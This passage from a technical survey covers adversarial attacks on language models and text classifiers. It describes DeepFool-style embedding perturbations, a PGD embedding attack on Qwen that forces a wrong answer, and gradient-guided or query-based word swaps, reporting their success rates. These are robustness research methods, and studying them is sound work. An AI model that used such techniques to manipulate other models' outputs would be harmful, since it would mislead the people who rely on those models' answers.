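Another of Beerens and Higham's attacks is closer to a true multi-token DeepFool. It linearises the logits for all the output tokens together and uses a solver to find the smallest total perturbation that gives each target token a higher logit than the current one. They used it to replace one randomly chosen token with the tenth most likely token at that position, while keeping the rest of the text the same. It succeeded on 8.4% of the images, compared with 8.5% for FGSM and 25.7% for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner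 perturbations were larger, around 0.3% of the image's length, but still invisible. Linearisation seems to work poorly when the target token starts far down the ranking, and a question with only two likely answers should be easier.

### A boundary that moves as the model writes

Many chat models write some text before the verdict, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose a model starts with "The review is" and then chooses between "positive" and "negative". We can compute the margin at that choice and its gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings. But the resulting perturbation may also change the opening words, and then the margin no longer applies because it was computed for the original opening.

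One option is to hold the generated text fixed and change only the prompt. The margin then has a gradient, but the distance doesn't account for any effect the prompt has through the text. The alternative is to regenerate the text after every step, which is closer to how people use the model. However, picking a token is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the margin can jump from one step to the next. If the model samples its tokens, the decision may also differ between runs on the same embeddings.

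The problem is greater when the model writes a long chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps before the answer. Wang and colleagues study this case theoretically. They describe reasoning as K repetitions of one function, which takes the previous internal state and the input and returns a new state. They assume that a difference between two states is multiplied by at most γ in each step, and that a difference δ between two inputs adds at most C × ‖δ‖ each time. The difference ε_K between the final states then satisfies

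‖ε_K‖ ≤ [A γ^K + C (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)] × ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible value of ‖ε₁‖ / ‖δ‖, the amplification in the first step. If the answer stays the same as long as the final state moves by less than R, every input change shorter than R divided by the square bracket is safe. For γ below 1, this safe length approaches R(1 − γ) / C as the reasoning gets longer. With γ = 0.5, C = 2 and R = 1, it approaches 0.25.

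Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes a model tolerate larger changes, but that no amount of reasoning removes the effect of those changes. The first claim follows from the formula only if A is greater than C / (1 − γ). In their set-up, reasoning starts from the same zero state for every input, so by their own assumption A can't exceed C. The bracket therefore grows with K, and the guaranteed safe length shrinks. With the numbers above and A = 2, the bracket is 3 after one step and 3.5 after two, and it approaches 4. The second claim doesn't follow from the formula either, because the effect can be zero even when its upper bound is above zero.

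Their experiments support both claims better. They collected many wordings of the instructions for three reasoning benchmarks, ran them on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how much the answers varied between wordings. The answers generally varied less when the reasoning had more steps. In tests that asked for up to 16 steps, the variation fell and then levelled off. The answers also varied more when the embeddings of the wordings were further apart, with a correlation of 0.62. That figure pools all the models and benchmarks, so it may partly reflect differences between models. The experiments reworded the prompts instead of taking gradient steps, so they show how sensitive the answers were to ordinary edits but don't locate the nearest boundary.

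A guaranteed safe length of this kind could still complement DeepFool, because it is a lower limit on the distance to the boundary and DeepFool's result is an upper limit. If no change shorter than 0.25 can alter the answer and DeepFool finds one of length 0.9 that does, the true distance lies between the two. For a real language model, though, Wang and colleagues estimate γ from data, so the safe length is not guaranteed.

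### A fixed-budget attack on Qwen

Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, used the setting closest to that of the algorithm above. They attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with public weights, by changing the embeddings of its prompt while keeping the text the same. They used PGD and limited the change to any single number in the embeddings to ε.

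They chose a target sentence and computed the model's loss on each of its tokens. The weights in the total loss shrink exponentially from one token to the next, because the later words depend on the model getting the early ones right. The PGD steps go in the direction that lowers the total loss.

The one reported example uses a prompt that lists three scores on a maths test, 91 for Marko, 88 for Milan and 62 for Dusan, and asks who got the best result. The unmodified model answered Marko. After the attack, it wrote the target sentence, "Milan got the best result."

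They call the perturbation small but give no values for the step size, the number of steps or ε, and report no success rate over a larger set of prompts. Their algorithm also lets the whole prompt change, so we can't tell whether the model compared the scores incorrectly or the attack altered its representation of the names or the numbers.

The original answer and the target differ at the name, so DeepFool's margin for this example would be the logit of "Marko" minus the logit of "Milan" at the first output token, or at the first point where the names differ if the model splits them into pieces. DeepFool would stop once "Milan" had the higher logit. PGD instead optimised the whole target sentence, which may have taken a larger change than switching the name required.

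### What a fixed budget reveals about the minimum

If a fixed-budget attack succeeds, the minimal perturbation is no larger than the budget, measured in the norm the attack used. If the attack changes each of N numbers by at most ε, the perturbation's Euclidean length is also at most ε × √N, which is about 152 × ε for the 30-token prompt. Without a value for ε, the Qwen result shows only that some perturbation crosses the decision boundary.

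After an attack succeeds, a line search can tighten the bound with a few forward passes and no new gradients. Repeating the attack with smaller budgets takes more compute, but it can also find a better direction.

*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* turns DeepFool into a fixed-budget attack by shrinking any perturbation longer than the budget to that length and leaving shorter ones unchanged. In the two-token example, a budget of 0.5 lowers the margin by 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so Yes still wins by 0.55. A budget of 1.0 is more than the 0.923 that DeepFool needs, so the perturbation stays at that length.

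If shrinking a DeepFool perturbation always makes it fail, as it does when the boundary is flat, the success rate at each budget is the share of prompts whose DeepFool distance is within that budget. For example, if half of a set of reviews flip at a budget of 0.5, their median DeepFool distance is about 0.5. Reporting each prompt's distance therefore gives the success rate at every budget instead of only one.

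### Direct uses of DeepFool on text

No published study appears to have run DeepFool on the prompt embeddings of a chat model and reported the distances. The closest examples either use text classifiers or use DeepFool as one part of a method for replacing words.

*TextBugger* (2018) includes DeepFool as a baseline for attacks on text classifiers. The baseline perturbs the embeddings and then replaces each with the nearest real word. This is close to the algorithm for prompts, but the classifiers had a fixed set of labels, and the goal was to produce text that misled them.

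Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, trained generative models (versions of T5, OPT and Llama) on classification tasks and gave them prompts such as "Choose the sentiment of this review?" followed by the text. Their attack replaced words, using DeepFool to help select the candidate replacements. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T5 from 91% to 33%, but that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama only from 95% to 82%. They report how often the attack succeeded and what share of the words it replaced, but not distances in embedding space.

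Yang and colleagues tested OPT both in its usual form, where the label has to win against every other token in the vocabulary, and with a classification head, an added final layer that has one output per label. For the model with 125 million parameters, the attack succeeded on 23% of the reviews without the head and on 32% with it. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, the success rates differed by at most about 1.4 percentage points. They suggest that DeepFool finds a good direction more easily through the head. If so, a small generative model can look more robust than it is because the attack works less well on it.

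Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, report distances, but in a different space. Their classifiers compress the whole text into one vector, then pass it through a few final layers to choose a label. Meng and Wattenhofer ran DeepFool on that vector and used the direction it found to choose between synonyms. In one film review, replacing "great" with "smashing" and "definitely" with "unquestionably" lowered the signed distance from 1.56 to −0.79 and the probability of the correct label from 96.4% to 15.9%.

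Those probabilities correspond to margins of about 3.28 and −1.67, and in both cases the margin is 2.1 times the distance. The gradient therefore had almost the same length at both points, so the distance added little information beyond the margin. The embeddings of a prompt still have to pass through all of the model's layers, so the length of the gradient there can vary widely from one prompt to the next, and the margin can't replace the distance.

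## Turning a perturbed embedding back into words

The perturbed embeddings that DeepFool produces are enough to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, but producing a prompt that a person could type requires replacing each one with a real token. This replacement can undo the flip in the model's decision or change what the text means.

Researchers developed most of the repairs between 2017 and 2020, on text classifiers far smaller than today's language models. Most of the recent attacks that change a few words no longer use the gradient.

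### Why a perturbed embedding is usually not a word

A gradient step almost never ends exactly on the embedding of a real token. Rounding each vector to the closest token solves this, but often gives back the original token. This happens whenever an embedding moves by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. In the two-token example, "plot" moves by 0.355, so it stays "plot" unless another token lies within 0.71 of it. DeepFool minimizes the size of the step, which makes rounding more likely to undo it.

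The direction of the step is also a problem, because DeepFool moves an embedding straight against its gradient and there may be no word in that direction. Suppose the other 50,000 tokens lie at equal distances from the original and in random directions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.04, and the best of 50,000 would be about 0.15. To cross the boundary, even the best replacement would have to lie six or seven times as far away as the boundary itself. Real embeddings are not random, since related words tend to cluster, so this is only a rough estimate.

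### Nearest-neighbour search

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong and colleagues (2018) ran DeepFool and a method related to FGSM on the embeddings of film reviews and news reports, then replaced each perturbed vector with the nearest word. They measured how much the text had changed with the Word Mover's Distance, which adds up how far the word vectors of one text must move to match those of another. They claimed that the new texts differed from the originals by only a few words, and often by one. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", so later tests by other groups are better evidence of how well the method works.

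The two-token example shows how rounding can fail. The embedding of "thin" starts at (1.0, 1.0), and DeepFool moves it to (1.0, 0.148). Suppose the only other words nearby are "slight" at (1.4, 0.2) and "dreadful" at (2.5, −0.2). The nearest word is "slight", at a distance of 0.40. Its second coordinate is 0.8 lower than that of "thin", and the margin falls by 1.2 for each unit that coordinate decreases, so the margin drops by 0.96, from 1.2 to 0.24. If the perturbed embedding of "plot" rounds back to "plot", the model still answers Yes.

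Lengthening the step can help, but DeepFool's usual overshoot of 2% is far too small. In this example, the step would have to be more than four times as long before "dreadful" became the nearest word to the moved embedding of "thin". The same factor applies to every token in the prompt, so "plot" would move by 1.5 instead of 0.355 and might well turn into another word. A factor large enough to change the important word can therefore also change many words that didn't need to change.

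The nearest word can also have the wrong meaning. *TextBugger* notes that in word2vec, an older set of word vectors, "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" because both appear in similar sentences. Such a swap would reverse any competent reader's answer, so it reveals no weakness in the model.

### Scoring every substitution with the gradient

Instead of moving the embedding first and looking for a word afterwards, we can ask what each real word would do to the margin. With e_i and g_i as before, and e_w for the embedding of a candidate word w, linearisation predicts that putting w in place of token i changes the margin by

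g_i · (e_w − e_i)

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, swaps single characters or whole words in a text. It uses the gradient to score every possible swap and picks the one it estimates will raise the model's loss most. A 30-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.5 million possible single swaps. Testing them all would take 1.5 million forward passes, while HotFlip needs only one gradient and some multiplication to score them.

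The formula predicts that replacing "thin" with "slight" changes the margin by −0.96, and replacing it with "dreadful" changes it by −1.44. Gradient scoring so picks "dreadful", which brings the margin to −0.24 and flips the answer. But "dreadful" is 1.92 from "thin", more than twice as far as "slight", and it makes the review harsher. The score depends only on how far a word lies along the gradient, so a word can score well however far it lies in other directions.

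A closer analogue of DeepFool would be to choose the shortest swap that the formula expects to flip the answer. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "flimsy" at (2.0, −0.05):

| Replacement for "thin" | Length of the change | Predicted margin | Cosine with the DeepFool step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slight" | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| "flimsy" | 1.45 | −0.06 | 0.72 |
| "dreadful" | 1.92 | −0.24 | 0.62 |

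Nearest-neighbour search still picks "slight", and gradient scoring still picks "dreadful". The shortest swap with a negative predicted margin is "flimsy". Choosing the word whose direction best matches the DeepFool step would give "slight" again, because cosine similarity doesn't measure how far a swap moves the embedding.

All these predictions rely on linearisation, which is least reliable for large changes, and swapping a word changes the embedding far more than a DeepFool step does. It is therefore safer to use the formula only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one and compute the real margin.

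### Measuring progress in the space of whole texts

Meng and Wattenhofer avoid linearising the effect of a word swap. As described earlier, they run DeepFool on the single vector into which a classifier compresses the whole text. Their attack repeats the following steps:

1. Replace each word in turn with an unknown word, and pick the one whose loss lowers the probability of the correct label most.
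2. Look up its synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database.
3. Run DeepFool on the text vector to find the nearest boundary point, and draw the arrow from the text vector to that point.
4. Put each synonym into the text, compute the new text vector, and measure how far it has moved along the arrow.
5. Keep the synonym that moves it furthest, or keep the original word if every synonym moves it backwards.

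The attack stops when the label changes or no words remain. Because it computes a real text vector for every synonym, it approximates only the boundary of the final layers. It has to run the encoder once for each synonym, which is manageable because a word has few of them.

Meng and Wattenhofer tested the attack on a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. They allowed up to 50 replacements in an IMDB film review and 25 in an item from AG's News, a collection of short news texts with four topic labels. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 96% of the reviews that the CNN had classified correctly and 99% of those the LSTM had, replacing about 3% of the words. On AG's News, it succeeded on 86% and 87%, replacing about 15% of the words. Film reviews average 258 words and news items 43, so the attack replaced roughly six to eight words per text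 in both datasets.

An earlier synonym attack, PWWS, succeeded on 89% and 84% of the film reviews. It uses word importance and the probability of the correct label, without geometry. This comparison doesn't show that DeepFool chose better synonyms. In the film review discussed earlier, the distance to the boundary was nearly proportional to the margin, and with two labels, a lower margin always means a lower probability of the correct one. If distance and margin are that closely related in most reviews, distance and probability would rank a word's synonyms in the same order. Meng and Wattenhofer's advantage over PWWS more likely comes from another difference, such as the order in which the attacks replace words. They also tested PWWS on only 1,000 texts per dataset because it was slow, but ran their own attack on the full test sets.

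They asked crowd workers to label 100 altered texts from each dataset and their originals. The workers' accuracy fell from 92% to 90% on the film reviews, but from 90% to 81% on the news items, where the attack had replaced a larger share of the words. Some of the successful attacks on news items therefore probably made the topic unclear to people as well.

The experiments covered only models that give each word the same vector in every context. BERT and other models with context-dependent vectors were left for future work. A chat model has no separate text encoder followed by a small classifier, so the closest equivalent to the encoder's output is the activation at the last token position, just before the unembedding. The boundary between Yes and No is flat there, apart from the normalisation step, so moving along the DeepFool direction is almost the same as lowering the margin. For a chat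 model, the method would then reduce to trying each synonym and keeping the one that gives the lowest margin.

### Staying close to real tokens

The search can also take the vocabulary into account from the start. One form of this idea, called relaxation, lets the embedding move freely but adds a penalty for being far from every real token. The search then minimises

f + λ × (distance to the nearest token)²

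where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Choosing λ is difficult. Suppose the embedding of "thin" can move only along the straight line to "slight", which is 0.89 long. Leaving "thin" lowers the margin but raises the penalty. If λ is above 1.2, the search stops before the halfway point, and rounding restores "thin". If λ is 1, the search passes the halfway point, where the penalty starts to pull it towards "slight", and ends 0.54 beyond that word. The margin there is −0.34, so the relaxed vector has flipped the answer. The penalty has shortened the final jump to a real word but not removed it, and rounding to "slight" brings the margin back up to 0.24, which undoes the flip.

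Another relaxation represents the token as a weighted mixture of real words, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the margin is linear, the best mixture puts all its weight on the word that gradient scoring would have picked, which is "dreadful" in the example. A mixture can therefore find a better word than gradient scoring only if the margin is curved or the search also penalizes distance.

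*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) describes iAdvT-Text, a method that restricts the perturbation instead of penalising it. Each word's perturbation is a weighted sum of directions towards other words in the vocabulary. To recover a text, the researchers found the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word that perturbation pointed to. In one example, replacing "this" with "that" changed a sentiment classifier's answer from Negative to Positive. The researchers report that earlier methods with unrestricted directions rarely produced texts that worked. However, they developed iAdvT-Text mainly for training classifiers, and they selected the published texts as typical examples, so the texts don't give a success rate.

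The remaining approach uses a second network to write the text. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) trains an encoder that turns a text into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into text. An attack such as FGSM or PGD perturbs the vector before it is decoded, and DeepFool could replace either attack. The decoder always produces real words, but it may reword the text even when the perturbation is very small. Isolating the perturbation's effect would require comparing the new text with the text decoded from the unperturbed vector.

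### DeepFool as a baseline for text attacks

Two groups used DeepFool with nearest-neighbour search as a baseline and found that it performed poorly, though for different reasons.

*TextBugger* compares it with FGSM, which uses the same rounding, and with a new attack, also called TextBugger. The new attack uses gradients to find the important words, tries five small edits on each, including misspellings and replacement with a similar word, and keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most. The paper tests the attacks on IMDB reviews, which average 216 words, and on single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews; these sentences average 32 words. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, followed by the share of words it changed.

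| Classifier and data | DeepFool | FGSM | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, IMDB | 30.0% (5.8%) | 41.1% (8.7%) | 95.2% (4.9%) |
| CNN, IMDB | 23.9% (2.7%) | 36.2% (10.6%) | 90.5% (4.2%) |
| LSTM, IMDB | 26.3% (3.6%) | 31.5% (9.0%) | 86.7% (6.9%) |
| Logistic regression, Rotten Tomatoes | 35.2% (4.9%) | 32.4% (4.3%) | 92.7% (6.1%) |
| CNN, Rotten Tomatoes | 28.5% (5.4%) | 25.7% (7.5%) | 85.1% (9.8%) |
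| LSTM, Rotten Tomatoes | 24.4% (11.3%) | 25.0% (6.6%) | 80.2% (10.2%) |

On IMDB, FGSM beat DeepFool on all three classifiers, the reverse of the 2015 results on images, and changed more words each time. We would expect this if rounding cancels many of DeepFool's shorter steps. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded in less than 3% of cases, so DeepFool's direction carried some information.

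These classifiers treat a misspelled word as unknown, so the new attack can erase an important word with a single typo. This advantage would be smaller against a chat model, which splits the misspelling into smaller tokens and can often still recognise the word. *TextBugger* measures how well its own texts keep their meaning, using edit distance, word overlap, distance between word vectors and similarity of sentence vectors. It doesn't report these measures for DeepFool because DeepFool's success rate was so low.

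In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) filled that gap by strengthening each attack until it lowered a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then comparing the quality of the texts. For DeepFool, they fixed the number of steps at five and searched for a suitable overshoot across several orders of magnitude. They measured word overlap with BLEU (scored from 0 to 100), similarity in meaning with the cosine between sentence vectors, and fluency with the difference between the probabilities that a language model assigned to the new and original texts.

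The results below are for an LSTM with an attention layer on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. Its accuracy was 96.8% before the attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Word overlap (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning (cosine × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool with nearest neighbours | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |

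An overlap of 3.1 means almost none of the original wording was left. Even when DeepFool only had to lower the accuracy to 86.8%, its overlap was just 13.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that mapping perturbed embeddings directly to words does not work for language.

The fluency scores for DeepFool's texts are less clear. On a plain LSTM, the texts scored 0.5, slightly more fluent than the originals, even though their word overlap was only 2.9. On the CNN, they scored −38.3, compared with −7.1 for HotFlip. Xu and colleagues take the occasional good scores as a sign that the automatic measures are unreliable. They had already rejected another fluency measure because it rated word salad as very acceptable.

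*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) attributes the garbled text to the method, which treats all tokens as equally vulnerable and replaces every one with its nearest neighbour. But in *TextBugger*, DeepFool with nearest neighbours changed only 3% to 11% of the words. The size of the overshoot probably explains the difference. When it is small, most perturbed embeddings are still closest to their original tokens, so the attack usually fails. Increasing it makes the attack succeed more often but garbles the text.

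Changing only a few words solved this problem. Like DeepFool's text version, TYC rounds perturbed embeddings to the nearest words, but it swaps them in one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, which raised the word overlap from 3 to 41. HotFlip and TextFooler also change one word at a time. TextFooler uses no gradients and instead removes each word in turn to see how much the model's scores change, then replaces the most important words with synonyms that pass several similarity checks. On longer Yelp reviews, HotFlip took 0.6 seconds per text, compared with 8 seconds for TextFooler. Using HotFlip to replace a single word in each Rotten Tomatoes sentence lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%.

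Xu and colleagues had crowd workers judge texts from TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler, but left out DeepFool because its automatic scores were so poor. The workers found that all three attacks sometimes changed the sentiment of the text. Replacing "good" with "tolerable" can change a classifier's label, but it also makes the review less positive, so the new label may be correct.

TextFooler's texts were the least successful at fooling BERT, which the attack had not targeted. Xu and colleagues noticed that these texts often landed just across the target classifier's boundary, with almost equal scores for the two labels. A minimal perturbation should land there, but another model's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place.

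*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) questions whether these experiments needed a gradient. The researchers estimated gradients by querying the classifier and used them to guide word swaps, but this barely improved on simple nearest-neighbour rules. They conclude that the classifiers in the standard tests were too easy to break for such comparisons to be very informative.

### Small word changes against large models

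Large language models are harder to fool with a few random edits. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on five text-classification datasets. It used PromptAttack, which asks a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, without analysing why the target gave its answer. PromptAttack changed the target's correct answer in at most 1.15% of cases, and in most of the tests it never succeeded.

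A guided search does better. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B using only the models' written replies. They asked each model for several guesses and its confidence in each, from "Lowest" to "Highest", and combined the replies into an estimated probability, which they used in place of the margin they couldn't see. Then they replaced up to five randomly chosen words with synonyms, one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the model's confidence in its answer.

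They took the synonyms from word vectors that others had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart, which makes words like "worst" and "better" less likely to be treated as synonyms. They also rejected any text whose similarity to the original was below 0.84. The success rates below count only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Success without guidance |
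|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics (AG's News) | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B, film-review sentiment | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | not available |
| Mistral-7B, yes-or-no questions | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 1.2% |

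The unguided attack, which comes from the same line of work as PromptAttack, rarely succeeded even on these smaller models. Its low success rate on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B is therefore weak evidence that larger models have more distant decision boundaries. A fairer test would run the guided search on the larger models too.

StrategyQA is the closest of these tasks to the Yes-or-No decisions discussed here. Both models answered only about 60% of its questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. So many of their margins were probably small, which would explain why so few swaps were enough. On Llama, a successful attack needed 11 queries on average, compared with 26 for film reviews.

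One of the film sentences contained the phrase "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Llama-3-8B classified the sentence as positive, with an estimated probability of 0.13 for Negative. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised this probability to 0.33, and then replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78, which changed the answer to Negative. The resulting phrase, "a blithely serious heed at young women", is odd English and no longer contains the word that expressed the praise. Successful attacks on this task had an average similarity score of 0.88, but the texts' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts them, rose from 70 to 111. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that a careful reader would give the same answer to both texts.

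Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, come closer to the margin as defined here. They tested Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and limited each model to a single output token. They converted the logits of A, B, C and D into probabilities and used these to guide changes to the question or the instruction. Replacing whole words generally lowered accuracy more than changing letters, probably because modern models are robust to typos.

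Dubrovsky and colleagues wanted to make one model fail while the other two still answered correctly. Without an extra rule that enforced this, the changes reduced all three models' accuracy by similar amounts, with average differences rarely above 5 percentage points. The models may have similar decision boundaries, or the edits may have made the questions harder to understand. TextFooler's altered texts, by contrast, had transferred poorly from small classifiers to BERT, so neither result is a safe guide to how word changes transfer in general.

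Larger rewrites succeed far more often than small edits. Sultana and colleagues had language models rewrite each text over up to eight rounds, with feedback on whether the target's answer had changed. Their more elaborate version succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases on GPT-4o and in 61% to 100% on Llama-3-70B. The method limits the change only through a language model's judgment of similarity, so these texts are not strictly minimal perturbations. In a simpler version, texts that kept only fragments of the original still received high similarity scores from that model.

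Few of these recent attacks use gradients. Confidence Elicitation and the rewriting methods need only the model's replies, and the search that Dubrovsky and colleagues describe uses answer probabilities. HotFlip and the DeepFool-based attack by Yang and colleagues do need gradients. Formento and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding gradients: the companies behind the most widely used models don't give users access to them, and projecting a continuous change back onto tokens tends to produce unnatural text that has lost its meaning.

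The second reason matters less to a researcher who has the model's weights and only wants a shortlist of swaps. The researcher can use one gradient to rank every single-word replacement in a prompt, then run the model to compute the real margin for the best few. The tests above don't include this two-step method on a chat model with a fixed pair of answers. They also use models released in 2024 or earlier, so their success rates may not hold for 2026 models.

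## What distances to the boundary show about language models

DeepFool gives a distance for every prompt, even when no real word matches the perturbed embeddings. This distance contains information about the model's answer that the model's confidence does not. It is harder to establish whether the distance also measures robustness, and much of the evidence comes from image networks.

### Distance and confidence

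An input with a larger margin can be closer to the boundary if its gradient is also larger. Suppose a model answers Yes to two prompts. The first has a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 10, and the second has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1. If Yes and No are the only possible answers, the probability of Yes is 98% for the first prompt and 73% for the second. Dividing each margin by the gradient's length gives estimated distances of 0.4 and 1.0, so a smaller perturbation should change the more confident answer.

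A developer can make a model look less confident without moving its decision boundary by raising the temperature T, the number by which every logit is divided before the softmax. At T = 2, the first margin drops from 4 to 2 and the probability of Yes from 98% to 88%. The gradient also halves, from 10 to 5, so the distance to the boundary is still 0.4.

Confidence can also change when someone rewords a prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a test that counts a confidence estimate as robust if it varies by at most ε across prompts with the same meaning. Values in a band of width ε have a standard deviation of at most ε/2, so the paper's robustness score must exceed 1 − ε/2, or 0.95 for ε = 0.1. A high score doesn't prove that every wording stays within the band, since one outlier among many prompts barely changes the standard deviation. The test also treats a fall in confidence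 from 98% to 75% as a failure, although the answer is still Yes.

*SALMAN* (2025) instead measures sensitivity, or how much a language model amplifies small differences between inputs, which is similar to what ‖g‖ measures. It also accounts for the reverse case, in which very different inputs produce similar outputs. Neither its measure nor ‖g‖ includes the margin, so an input with high sensitivity could still be far from the boundary.

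### A boundary between whole texts

The decision boundary is easy to define for two fixed answers. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines one for all the texts a model might write, as the set of prompts for which two different texts are equally probable and no other text is more probable.

Nobody can compute this boundary exactly. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and supports texts of up to 32,768 tokens, so the number of possible texts has about 170,000 digits. Liang and colleagues therefore give each prompt x a score, the decision potential:

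Φ(x) = [log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x)]²

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable texts. The score is zero on the boundary and positive elsewhere, and its values over many prompts form the Decision Potential Surface. If the answer is a single token and Yes and No rank first and second, Φ is f². The two prompts above would score 16 and 1, although the first is closer to the boundary. The decision potential therefore measures confidence and contains no information about slope.

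To estimate Φ, Liang and colleagues sample K texts from the model and use the two most probable ones in the sample. Their main error bound is

2R² × √(ln(4/δ) / (2K))

where R is the gap in log-probability between the most and least probable sampled texts. They claim that it holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, minus a term for the risk of missing the top texts. The bound can be very loose. With R = 50, K = 2,500 and δ = 0.05, it is about 148. The proof also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample can stray from its expected value, but applies it to the largest value in the sample. If the most probable text has a probability of one in a million, 2,500 samples will almost certainly miss it.

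A second bound avoids this problem. Suppose the sample contains the top text and at least one text whose log-probability is within η of the runner-up's. If Δ is the true gap between the top two, the error is at most η(2Δ + η). Drawing ln(2/δ) / p samples is enough to meet this condition with probability at least 1 − δ, where p is the smaller of the top text's probability and the combined probability of the texts near the runner-up. If the top text has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 10%, 37 samples include both at least 95% of the time, in which case the error is zero. If the top text has a probability of one in a million, the formula requires 3.7 million samples.

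Liang and colleagues tested the estimate on Llama-3.2-1B with up to 20,000 samples per prompt, using the 20,000-sample estimate as the reference. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases. They consider this acceptable because Φ is a square, but the estimate is least reliable near the boundary. For a prompt exactly on the boundary, an error of 64 produces an apparent margin of 8, which makes one text look about 3,000 times as probable as the other. If the true margin is 20, the same error changes it by only about 1.5.

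Their sampling method causes another problem for short answers. At each step it keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If Yes has a probability of 98%, the sampler always returns Yes and never finds a runner-up. One-token answers don't need sampling, because a single forward pass gives every logit.

Liang and colleagues also state that changing the temperature does not move their boundary. This is true for single tokens, but can fail for longer texts if the temperature applies to each token separately, as it usually does. Suppose a text starts with A 60% of the time and then continues in one of two equally likely ways, so each A text has a probability of 30%. The other 40% of the time it starts with B, and one continuation then has a probability of 90%, which makes that text the most probable at 36% overall. At T = 0.5, each A text rises to 35% and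 the B text falls to 30%, so the A texts become the most probable.

Many crossings of a boundary between whole texts probably change only the wording and not the decision, because the competing texts are most alike near the boundary. By Liang and colleagues' own definition, prompts with low Φ are the closest to a tie, although their paper describes them as the most confident cases. The top two texts differed by an average of 15% in edit distance when Φ was below 0.1, compared with 32% across all prompts with Φ below 10.

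This makes their maps of the surface hard to interpret. They compared models before and after safety training on harmful requests, found that training made the surface lower and flatter, and took this as evidence of broad regions that favour refusal. But the score is also low when a model gives nearly equal probability to two wordings of the same refusal, even if it is almost certain to refuse.

They also mapped Llama-2-7B after training it to forget a Harry Potter book. When the model had no further training on other text, the surface became jagged even in areas unrelated to the book. The maps place prompts on a plane and fill the gaps by interpolation, so how smooth they look depends partly on the layout.

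### Irregular boundaries in in-context learning

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, mapped the decision boundaries that result. Their prompts listed pairs of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and asked for the label of a new pair. Because each input had only two numbers, they could cover the whole space with a 50 × 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries. A grid with 50 points per dimension over the 23,040 embedding numbers of a 30-token prompt would need 50^23,040 queries.

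The tested models ranged from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples, maps of their predictions showed scattered patches of the wrong label. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, produced a smooth boundary with fewer examples. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their boundaries were not smoother. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 also raised accuracy but did not remove the patches.

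Small changes to the set-up moved the patches. Reordering the 32 examples gave Llama-3-8B a different map each time, and changing the label names also altered the map. Storing the weights of Llama-2-7B in 4 bits instead of 8 flipped answers mainly where the two labels had probabilities near 50%.

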